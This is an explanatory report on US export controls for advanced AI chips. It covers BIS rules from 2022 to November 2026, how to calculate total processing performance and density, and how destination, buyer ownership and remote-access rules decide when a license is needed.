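# US export controls on advanced AI chips, and how far they reach into allied countries and orbit

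## What the AI chip export controls are and how they developed

The US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government license before they send the most powerful AI chips, or servers containing them, to certain countries, buyers and users. They mainly target China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and has revised them repeatedly since October 2022. The rules apply to shipments from the United States, to resales by foreign owners, and to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Since November 19, 2026, they have also covered chips in foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

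### Why computing power became a controlled good

An AI accelerator is a chip that does a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once, mostly the multiplications and additions that make up an AI model. Most accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which originally drew the images in video games. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are two accelerators named in the export rules.

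A model begins as a structure of such operations with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, its outputs are largely meaningless, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Developers train the model by feeding it data and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The structure is often publicly known or fairly easy to reconstruct. The trained weights are the valuable part, and producing them takes a great deal of computing.

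Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, and each chip has a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second but reaches only 40 percent of that in practice. The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or almost 8,000 years on a single chip. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs roughly 29,000 chips. The chips also need fast links between them because they all adjust the same weights.

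Producing one answer with a trained model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but running the model still requires many chips. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, so one copy of such a model needs eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. A company that runs 2,000 copies to serve its customers needs 16,000 chips.

This need for hardware makes computing power convenient to control. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, but tens of thousands of accelerators have to be shipped, housed and powered. In January 2025 BIS wrote that leading developers had increased the computing power used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade and were still multiplying it every year. It concluded that it could regulate who can build the most advanced models by controlling the chips.

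The US government's reasons for the controls are mostly military. When BIS wrote the first rule in 2022, it determined that certain foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use advanced AI to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also expected them to use AI to monitor citizens on a large scale. In the 2025 framework, BIS also cited an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful offensive cyber operations.

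### Legal authority and vocabulary

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the president signed on August 13 as part of that year's defense authorization law. ECRA lets the government keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them and prohibit unauthorized movements, according to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and "dual-use" goods, software and technology. Dual-use items, such as AI chips, have both civilian and military applications.

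ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and collect comments before the rule takes effect. Many of the chip rules have therefore been "interim final rules", which take effect first and invite comments afterwards, so a company with servers on order may have very little time to adjust. BIS put the latest one on public display on November 16, 2026. It took effect three days later, and the comment period runs to January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

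The EAR regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country. Sending a server from California to Kuala Lumpur is an export. If its Malaysian owner sells it to a firm in Vietnam, that is a reexport. If the owner gives it to another Malaysian company or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, even if the server never moves. Different rules can apply to each. In January 2026, BIS eased its rules for some sales to China, but only for exports from the United States. The same chip shipped to China from a warehouse in a third country is still subject to the older, stricter rules.

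An exporter first checks the control list, which gives each type of item a code, to find out whether moving an item requires a license. The chips are mainly listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Anything over the performance limits in those entries is an "advanced computing item".

The exporter then checks the destination. BIS groups countries by the kind of risk it sees in them, and one country can belong to several groups. The most relevant here are D:1, for national security concerns; D:4, for missile technology; and D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under these rules, China includes Hong Kong, and Macau is treated like a D:5 country.

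A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets a company ship without applying for a license if it meets the exception's conditions. BIS also approves some recipients in advance as "validated end users", and in 2024 it opened that program to data centers.

When a company has to apply for a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses by default unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other agencies that examine applications weigh each one on its facts, and may still refuse it. Both policies still require a license, which news reports that BIS has "allowed" a chip can obscure. When BIS moved certain chips for China to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications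 a year, because companies are more willing to apply when refusal is less likely.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

The main steps, with the details left for later sections, were these:

- October 7, 2022: BIS released the first rule, which restricted China's access to advanced chips, to computers containing them and to some of the equipment for making them.
- October 17, 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries. From November 17 it also applied a headquarters test: a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or elsewhere in D:5 or Macau, needed a license wherever in the world it was buying.
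- December 2, 2024: BIS tightened the controls on chipmaking, on high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor) and on foreign-made goods. It also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that face special license requirements, as Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, reported.
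- January 15, 2025: In its last days the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for advanced chips going to any country. It would also have brought in the first export controls on model weights, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.
- May 13, 2025: Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and told BIS's enforcement officials not to apply it.
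- January 15, 2026: BIS moved exports of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions. The law firm Covington (2026) warned that Chinese regulators, who reportedly disfavored such imports, might block many of the sales themselves.
- May 31, 2026: BIS confirmed in written guidance that the headquarters test from 2023 still applied to the most powerful chips.
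- November 19, 2026: A new interim final rule brought in controls on remote access, meaning the use of a chip's computing power over a network. It also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, tightened the rules for chip manufacturers and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

For eighteen months the regulations contained a worldwide license requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had publicly promised not to enforce. The Diffusion Rule had also moved part of the older headquarters test into the same section as that requirement, so exporters had some reason to wonder whether the test had lapsed too. BIS answered them in the page-and-a-half *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Morrison Foerster describes the long-run trend as expansion "in fits and starts", which seems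 fair, although the January 2026 step eased the controls.

The November 2026 rule came out when the diversion of chips to China was drawing worldwide attention. The trade publication Nextgov called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The official text uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" because an executive order changed the government's terms, but it refers to the same chips.

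### Official aims and main objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has described the 2022 and 2023 rules as a way to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". The 2026 rule extends that aim to rented computing. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The controls also serve a second aim, set out in ECRA itself, of keeping the United States ahead in technology. BIS cited American leadership as a reason to tighten the rules in January 2025 and to loosen them a year later. The press release announcing the remote access controls also commits the government to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commercial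 use.

Some of the sharpest objections to the controls came from the US government itself. The Trump administration argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Industry and allied governments had also protested. Chip sellers argue that each sale they lose in China leaves a customer for a Chinese competitor. Lawyers complain of uncertainty, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the November 2026 rule's claims about the legality of earlier data center arrangements "contestable". Other critics find the controls too weak, since for years Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import.

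### The questions an exporter has to answer

In practice the rules come down to five questions, best taken in order. The first two are whether the item is controlled and whether it is moving in a way that the EAR regulate. If either answer is no, the chip rules require no license. The other three concern the destination, the buyer and the use, and a problem with any one of them can trigger a license requirement. The questions are applied below to an American company selling AI servers to a data center operator in Malaysia.

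1. What is the item? The seller compares the chips in the servers with the limits in the control list. If they fall below all of them, the chip rules drop out, though other parts of the EAR, such as the Entity List, may still apply.

2. Is there an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer? Shipping the servers to Malaysia is plainly an export. Renting out time on them is a different matter. BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new controls therefore attach to the movement of the chips and to changes in their use.

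3. Where is it going? Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, so the shipment needs a license unless the operator qualifies for the exclusion for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent.

4. Who is the buyer? If the operator's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, the sale needs a license for that reason too, and would need one if the servers were going to France.

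5. Who will use the computing power? Even an operator with no Chinese owner can bring the sale under the controls if the seller knows that it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), this question stays open after delivery: an operator that takes on such customers later has to obtain a license itself.

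## Measuring a chip against the control thresholds

An American company selling servers to Malaysia must first determine whether the chips inside them exceed the control list's limits, which depends on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, and performance density measures how much it can do per square millimeter of silicon.

### The formulas and the limits

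The formulas and limits are in control list entry 3A090, reprinted in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Manufacturers' datasheets usually count it as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. Such a figure already includes the doubling, so the exporter only multiplies it by the bit length.

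The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and they run faster on shorter numbers. The exporter calculates TPP at each length and uses the highest result. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same.

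The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing) made with "non-planar" transistors. Chipmakers adopted these raised, three-dimensional transistors at around the 16-nanometer generation, so the definition covers the processing silicon of every modern AI chip. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

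A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter category, if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

It falls under 3A090.b if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

A data center chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a performance density of 6.7 on a 300-square-millimeter die, which puts it in 3A090.a. On a 500-square-millimeter die, the density is 4 and the chip falls in 3A090.b. On an 800-square-millimeter die, the density is 2.5 and neither category applies.

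BIS amended the control list again in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's list of the changes includes none to these limits. An additional presumption that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a applies to foundries but not to other sellers.

### How the H20 came to sit below the limits

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same processing performance but links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with its links similarly slowed. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it,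 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained leading models on chips it had bought legally.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed as a test, which brought both chips under control based on their computing performance alone. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but said it had rewritten entry 3A090 to make the calculations easier.

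BIS added density at the same time, to stop buyers from assembling the equivalent of a banned chip out of smaller ones. If a designer cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would remain in 3A090.a. The designer would have to cut the H100 into at least ten equal pieces, each with a TPP of about 1,582, to get below the 1,600 floor, where density no longer matters. Putting the ten back into one package would not help, because the exporter would have to add their TPPs together.

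The density thresholds also make it expensive to design a chip that falls just outside the controls. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon to get its density below 1.6, and current chipmaking machines print at most about 858 square millimeters in one exposure. The most powerful single-die chip that avoids the controls would therefore have a TPP just under 2,400 and need more than 750 square millimeters.

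The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, sits almost exactly there. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent below the limit. Its die is the size of the H100's, but most of the computing capacity is turned off, which gives a density of 2.9. Nvidia gives up about 85 percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity and still pays for the whole die. But it could restore the fast links because BIS no longer counted them, and the H20 has the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second.

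A chip below the 3A090 thresholds can still be on the control list. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes a lower entry, 3A991.p, for chips that perform 8 trillion or more operations a second. The Institute for Progress placed the H20 under 3A991.p or the matching computer entry, 4A994. Those entries require far fewer licenses, but the chip is still subject to controls on particular uses, including use in a Chinese supercomputer. The government relied on that supercomputer control in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that H20 exports to China needed a license.

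### Current chips compared

The table uses the rates that Nvidia and AMD publish for "dense" calculations, as the technical notes require. Many chips can skip multiplications when some of a model's weights are zero, a technique called sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that results, which on Nvidia's chips is usually twice the dense rate.

| Chip | Dense operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Entry |
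|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below 3A090 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 at 16 bits | 20,912 | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 at 8 bits | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 17,500 at 8 bits | about 140,000 | about 22,000 | 3A090.a |

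Nvidia announced that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would go on sale in the second half of 2026. Its TPP is harder to determine than the others because Nvidia gives two 4-bit rates, 35,000 trillion operations a second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference (running a finished model). The training rate gives the TPP of 140,000 in the table. The inference rate would give 200,000, but it depends on a compression feature, and it is debatable whether that counts as dense processing. Either figure is around thirty times the limit or more, so the chip's classification is the same.

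Precision does matter for AMD's MI325X, because its TPP is less than half a percent below 21,000, the dividing line BIS uses when it reviews license applications for China.

### Memory bandwidth

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but according to the Institute for Progress it is 20 percent faster at inference. The reason is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from the memory beside it. As the table shows, the H20's bandwidth is 19 percent higher than the H100's.

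A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, or the full set of weights 48 times, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. The limit is 57 on the H20 and 69 on the H200. Each token requires only two operations per weight, so an H20 serving one user at full speed uses less than 3 percent of its computing capacity.

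But operators rarely serve one user at a time. They process many requests together, so each reading of the weights produces a token for every user in the batch. On the figures above, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, at a total of about 2,100 tokens a second. The H100 matches that total at about 44 users and could in principle reach 14,000 tokens a second with a large enough batch. In practice, each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth, which limits the H100 and makes long conversations relatively favorable to the H20. The H20's 20 percent advantage therefore holds for small batches, but it can become a large deficit for big batches or for reading long prompts, where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

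The Institute for Progress argued that BIS had set its limits when inference played only a small part in frontier development. Developers have since begun using inference to generate training data, to train models by reinforcement learning and to let models reason for longer before answering. The institute proposed that BIS either add memory bandwidth to the limits in 3A090 or control any data center chip that shares a package with high-bandwidth memory of a controlled type. It preferred a measure that BIS could easily update, which favors the bandwidth limit.

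BIS has since adopted memory bandwidth as a measure for reviewing export applications, but it doesn't use it to decide whether a chip is in 3A090, and the H20 remains outside that category. The January 2026 policy of case-by-case review for China covers only chips with a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Federal Register (2026). DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is a fast type of it. To calculate the total, an exporter adds up the bandwidth to all of a chip's DRAM, inside or outside its package. The exporter may leave out the bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches over its links to other devices only if it has counted it as "interconnect bandwidth" (Federal Register, 2026).

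High-bandwidth memory has its own control when it is shipped separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced it in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and companies had to comply from December 31 of that year. Entry 3A090.c covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. A typical HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 7.4 per square millimeter, well over the limit. The control does not apply once the memory shares a package with a chip whose main function is processing. The stacks inside an H20 would therefore need a license under 3A090.c to go to China on their own, but not as part of the finished chip.

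### Servers and gaming cards

Companies mostly ship AI chips inside servers. Entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain a chip over the limits. 4A090.a applies if any chip in them meets 3A090.a, and 4A090.b applies if any meets 3A090.b. The exporter tests each chip separately and does not add up their TPP. A server with one H100 is therefore controlled, while a server with eight H20s is not, even though its combined TPP of 18,944 is higher than an H100's.

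Many servers also encrypt data, and encryption equipment has its own entries. To keep the chip controls in force for servers classified under an encryption code, BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries in 2023. For instance, an encrypting server that contains H100s may belong in 5A992.z rather than plain 5A992, which usually carries few restrictions. High-bandwidth memory does not trigger a .z classification.

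Chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centers are excluded from both 3A090.a and 3A090.b if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. A server that contains only such chips is also outside 4A090. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,285 and is controlled, though it may qualify for a license exception. Nvidia released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its density of about 7.7 would put a data center chip in 3A090.a, but as a gaming card it is exempt.

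This exclusion depends on what the manufacturer designed and advertised the chip for. Filling a data center with gaming cards does not change the cards' classification, although the buyer's identity and plans can still create a license requirement.

### What TPP leaves out

In theory, a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If H20s reach the same 40 percent of their peak, it needs about 196,000 of them. They would use nearly seven times as much silicon and, at 400 watts each against 700, almost four times as much electricity. A group that large is also harder to coordinate, so the real number would probably be higher. The limits make such a project much more expensive, but a rich buyer could still carry it out.

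The Institute for Progress put China's orders from Nvidia in early 2025 at over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, and called that over six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. That ratio holds for the number of chips. If Colossus had about 200,000 chips and all were H100s, the orders had slightly less total TPP than Colossus and nearly eight times its memory bandwidth. That made them roughly equivalent to one Colossus for training and nearly eight for some kinds of inference.

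Some BIS rules do count total computing power. The supercomputer control depends on the computing power in one facility, and the Institute for Progress calculated that the buyers would have had to spread their H20s over about 500 data centers, with fewer than 2,700 chips in each, to stay within it. The November 2026 rule on rented computing also adds up TPP across a data center, with a threshold of 12,000,000. But 3A090 itself applies to each chip separately, so it does not cover chips with a TPP of 1,599, however many there are.

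### Common mistakes in the calculation

Any of three mistakes can give the H100 a TPP of about 31,600, twice the correct value. The seller may have used the sparse rate, doubled a datasheet figure that already counts two operations, or used 32 as the bit length because the chip adds up its 16-bit products in 32-bit form. A result exactly double the expected one suggests one of these mistakes. The H100 needs a license for China either way, but doubling would give the H20 an apparent TPP of 4,736, wrongly placing it in 3A090.b, and would put the MI325X far above the 21,000 threshold.

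Understating TPP is more dangerous because it can lead a company to ship without a license. Scientific users often quote a chip's speed at 64 bits, which for the H100 is 67 trillion operations a second. That gives a TPP of only 4,288, which would move the chip from 3A090.a to 3A090.b. With newer chips, the risk is overlooking the speed at low bit lengths. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has a TPP of about 40,000 at 8 bits but about 60,000 at 4 bits, and the higher figure counts.

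Product names can also mislead. Nvidia sells one version of the H100 on a plug-in card that does 756 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 12,096, so a seller needs the datasheet for the exact part. A seller who classifies only the loose chips, or reads only the encryption code on a server's paperwork, can miss 4A090 and the .z entries.

Even a careful calculation relies on the manufacturer's figures. BIS defines the rate as the theoretical maximum but tells exporters to assume that this is the highest value the manufacturer claims. The two could differ for a chip like the H20 if someone re-enabled its disabled parts, a case that 3A090 does not address. For H200-class sales to China under the January 2026 policy, however, BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample from each shipment and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed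 and memory capacity before the chips leave the country.

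## Deciding whether a shipment needs a license

An exporter needs a license to ship a chip that falls under 3A090 or 4A090 if either the destination or the buyer triggers the requirement. The review policy then largely determines whether applying is worthwhile.

### The destination

The basic license requirement covers countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Macau. Kazakhstan is in D:1, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in D:4, and China is in all three. The 2023 version exempted countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners, so it did not cover Israel even though Israel is in D:4. The Diffusion Rule merged these requirements into its worldwide one. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored them.

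The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass chips on. The requirement covers transfers within these countries as well as shipments to them, so a Malaysian company needs a license even to sell its servers to a buyer in Malaysia. The rule gives goods already in transit when it took effect a conditional 30-day grace period, which ends on December 19, 2026.

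The exclusion for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent requires whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips to report to BIS. A seller therefore has more to do for an American customer in Singapore than for one in Ohio. It must establish who the ultimate parent is, keep the evidence and file the report. Companies from allied countries have no similar exclusion, so a Japanese bank that wants AI servers for its Singapore office needs a license even though an American bank in the same building does not.

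The exclusion's wording leaves some doubt about shared arrangements. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as covering US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and the end user is the party that uses them. They are often the same company, but a Malaysian landlord might buy servers and lease all of them to an American cloud provider. Under the law firm's wording, having an American end user might be enough for the exclusion to apply. BIS's own summary refers to chips "destined to" US-headquartered companies, which fits the landlord's purchase less well. A careful seller would ask BIS before relying on the exclusion.

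The new rule's end-use control applies to data centers anywhere that serve companies headquartered in countries under an arms embargo. Shipments to those countries already needed a license. News summaries can mislead about where the restricted data centers are. The one accompanying *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) places them in the embargoed countries.

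Destination alone still does not create a license requirement for most of Europe, Japan, South Korea and many other places. Anyone who wants to divert chips could therefore have them delivered to a country that is not yet on the list. BIS has partly prepared for this. The Secretary of Commerce can add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, though each addition is likely to come after the chips have gone through. BIS has also warned countries that tolerate evasion that they may face import restrictions or a less favorable position in the export control system.

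A more common mistake is to treat the first stop as the destination. If a seller flies servers to a freight company in Tokyo for delivery to Bangkok, it has exported them to Thailand. The shipping papers may show a Japanese address, while the order, the warranty registration or the installation contract shows a Thai one. The seller can catch the mistake by comparing these documents before shipping.

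### The buyer's headquarters

BIS introduced the headquarters test because a Chinese company can register a subsidiary almost anywhere and would easily pass a test based on location alone. Under the headquarters test, the exporter traces the buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent. Suppose a company in Penang belongs to a Singapore holding company, which belongs to a Cayman Islands company run from Hangzhou. A sale to the Penang company needs a license because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

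It was unclear whether the test had survived the unenforced Diffusion Rule because of where the test sat in the regulations. In 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS put it among the controls on end users, in section 744.23, where it covered both 3A090.a and 3A090.b chips and the matching computers. The Diffusion Rule moved only the part covering the more powerful .a items to section 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide license requirement.

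BIS probably did not intend the test to lapse for those items. The weaker .b chips had stayed in the old section, so if the test had lapsed, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a license for a modest accelerator but not for Nvidia's best chips. There is still some case for thinking it lapsed, since BIS had not listed any paragraphs that survived its promise of non-enforcement.

The agency did not settle the matter until May 31, 2026. Its guidance limited the promise to the Diffusion Rule's requirements for other buyers, so the headquarters test had applied all along. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the administration had left a loophole open for a year and that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped through it.

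BIS did not require genuine data center operators to stop using, storing or servicing the chips that did go through "until further notice". Sellers face more legal risk. If the requirement never lapsed, a shipment made to a Chinese subsidiary without a license in, for example, February 2026 was a violation when it happened, and Crowell & Moring advises companies with such shipments to consider disclosing them voluntarily. BIS has the stronger argument on the text, but proving that a seller broke the rule willfully, which a criminal case requires, would probably be much harder for a shipment made during that year.

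The test works best when a corporate family has one clear parent, and less well when ownership is scattered. If three unconnected Chinese investors each hold 30 percent of a Singapore company, the company has no obvious ultimate parent in China, though Chinese investors own 90 percent of it. If a founder moves a company's top management from Shenzhen to Singapore, the exporter has to judge whether the headquarters really moved. Where the executives work, where the board meets and where the money comes from are better evidence than the address on the letterhead.

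Sellers often misjudge whether a shipment needs a license because they stop tracing the buyer's ownership too early. A certificate of incorporation from Kuala Lumpur and a list of Malaysian directors prove only that a Malaysian company exists. The seller needs the shareholder register for each layer of ownership above that company.

### The Entity List and the suspended affiliates rule

The exporter also has to check whether any party to the shipment is on the Entity List. A committee of several US agencies adds a foreign party to the list if it reasonably believes that the party is involved in, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. As Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* explains, BIS usually reviews license applications for listed parties under a policy or presumption of denial, and exporters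 lose most license exceptions. For many listed Chinese technology companies, exporters need a license for everything subject to the EAR, including chips like the H20 that fall below the 3A090 thresholds.

The list traditionally covered the named company but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed manufacturer could therefore set up a subsidiary under a new name, and a seller that checked only the name would find no match. On September 30, 2025, BIS published an interim final rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, that extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties.

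BIS adds together the stakes that listed companies hold in a buyer. If one listed company owns 30 percent and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent and the buyer is covered. If the two owners face different license requirements, BIS applies the more restrictive one, as the law firm O'Melveny points out. Indirect holdings also count. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns half of the buyer, the buyer is covered, even though the listed company's economic share is only 30 percent.

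Exporters also took on what BIS called an "affirmative duty" to determine who owns the other parties to a transaction, according to Mayer Brown (2025). This is much harder than checking names against a published list, which takes seconds, because no public register lists the owners of every company in the world.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a US-China trade truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the truce, and China's behavior supports that. On the day the US extension took effect, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that it would suspend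 its export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Whether the rule returns in January seems to depend more on the trade talks than on how well it works.

As of early December 2026, a listed parent does not by itself bring an unlisted subsidiary under the Entity List. For advanced chips, the headquarters test already covers Chinese subsidiaries, so the suspension matters more for chips below the 3A090 limits and for joint ventures in which a listed Chinese company holds exactly half and a local partner holds the rest. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) recommends that companies trace their customers' ownership before the rule returns, keep records of the effort and rewrite their contracts, because the usual export clause does not cover ownership.

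### How BIS reviews applications for China

The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, AMD's MI325X is narrowly within them, and Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds both.

The H100 is within these limits, despite claims that it exceeds them. It has the same TPP as the H200 and less memory bandwidth, and BIS describes the policy as covering the H200 and its equivalents "as well as less advanced chips". The mistake may come from calculating TPP with the sparse rate, or from the bandwidth Nvidia first advertised for the H100 NVL. That figure, 7,800 gigabytes a second, was the total for a pair of cards with 3,900 each.

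The relaxation depends on the route as well as the chip:

| Route and end user | H200-class chip | Blackwell B200 |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States to an end user in China or Macau | Case by case | Presumption of denial |
| From a third country to an end user in China or Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| To a Chinese-headquartered company outside China and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

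The last row is surprising because a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, even though the United States could presumably inspect the Malaysian one more easily. The Federal Register text makes this policy clear but gives no reason for it.

To get case-by-case review, the applicant must submit a set of certifications or commit to submitting them before export. Otherwise, BIS presumes denial. Several of the certifications protect American supply. The applicant must show that exports to China will not delay any existing or new order from US customers for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. Read strictly, the capacity condition is severe. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips come from closely related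 manufacturing processes at the same Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, so in a shortage, any capacity used to make H200s for China could arguably have made chips that American customers wanted.

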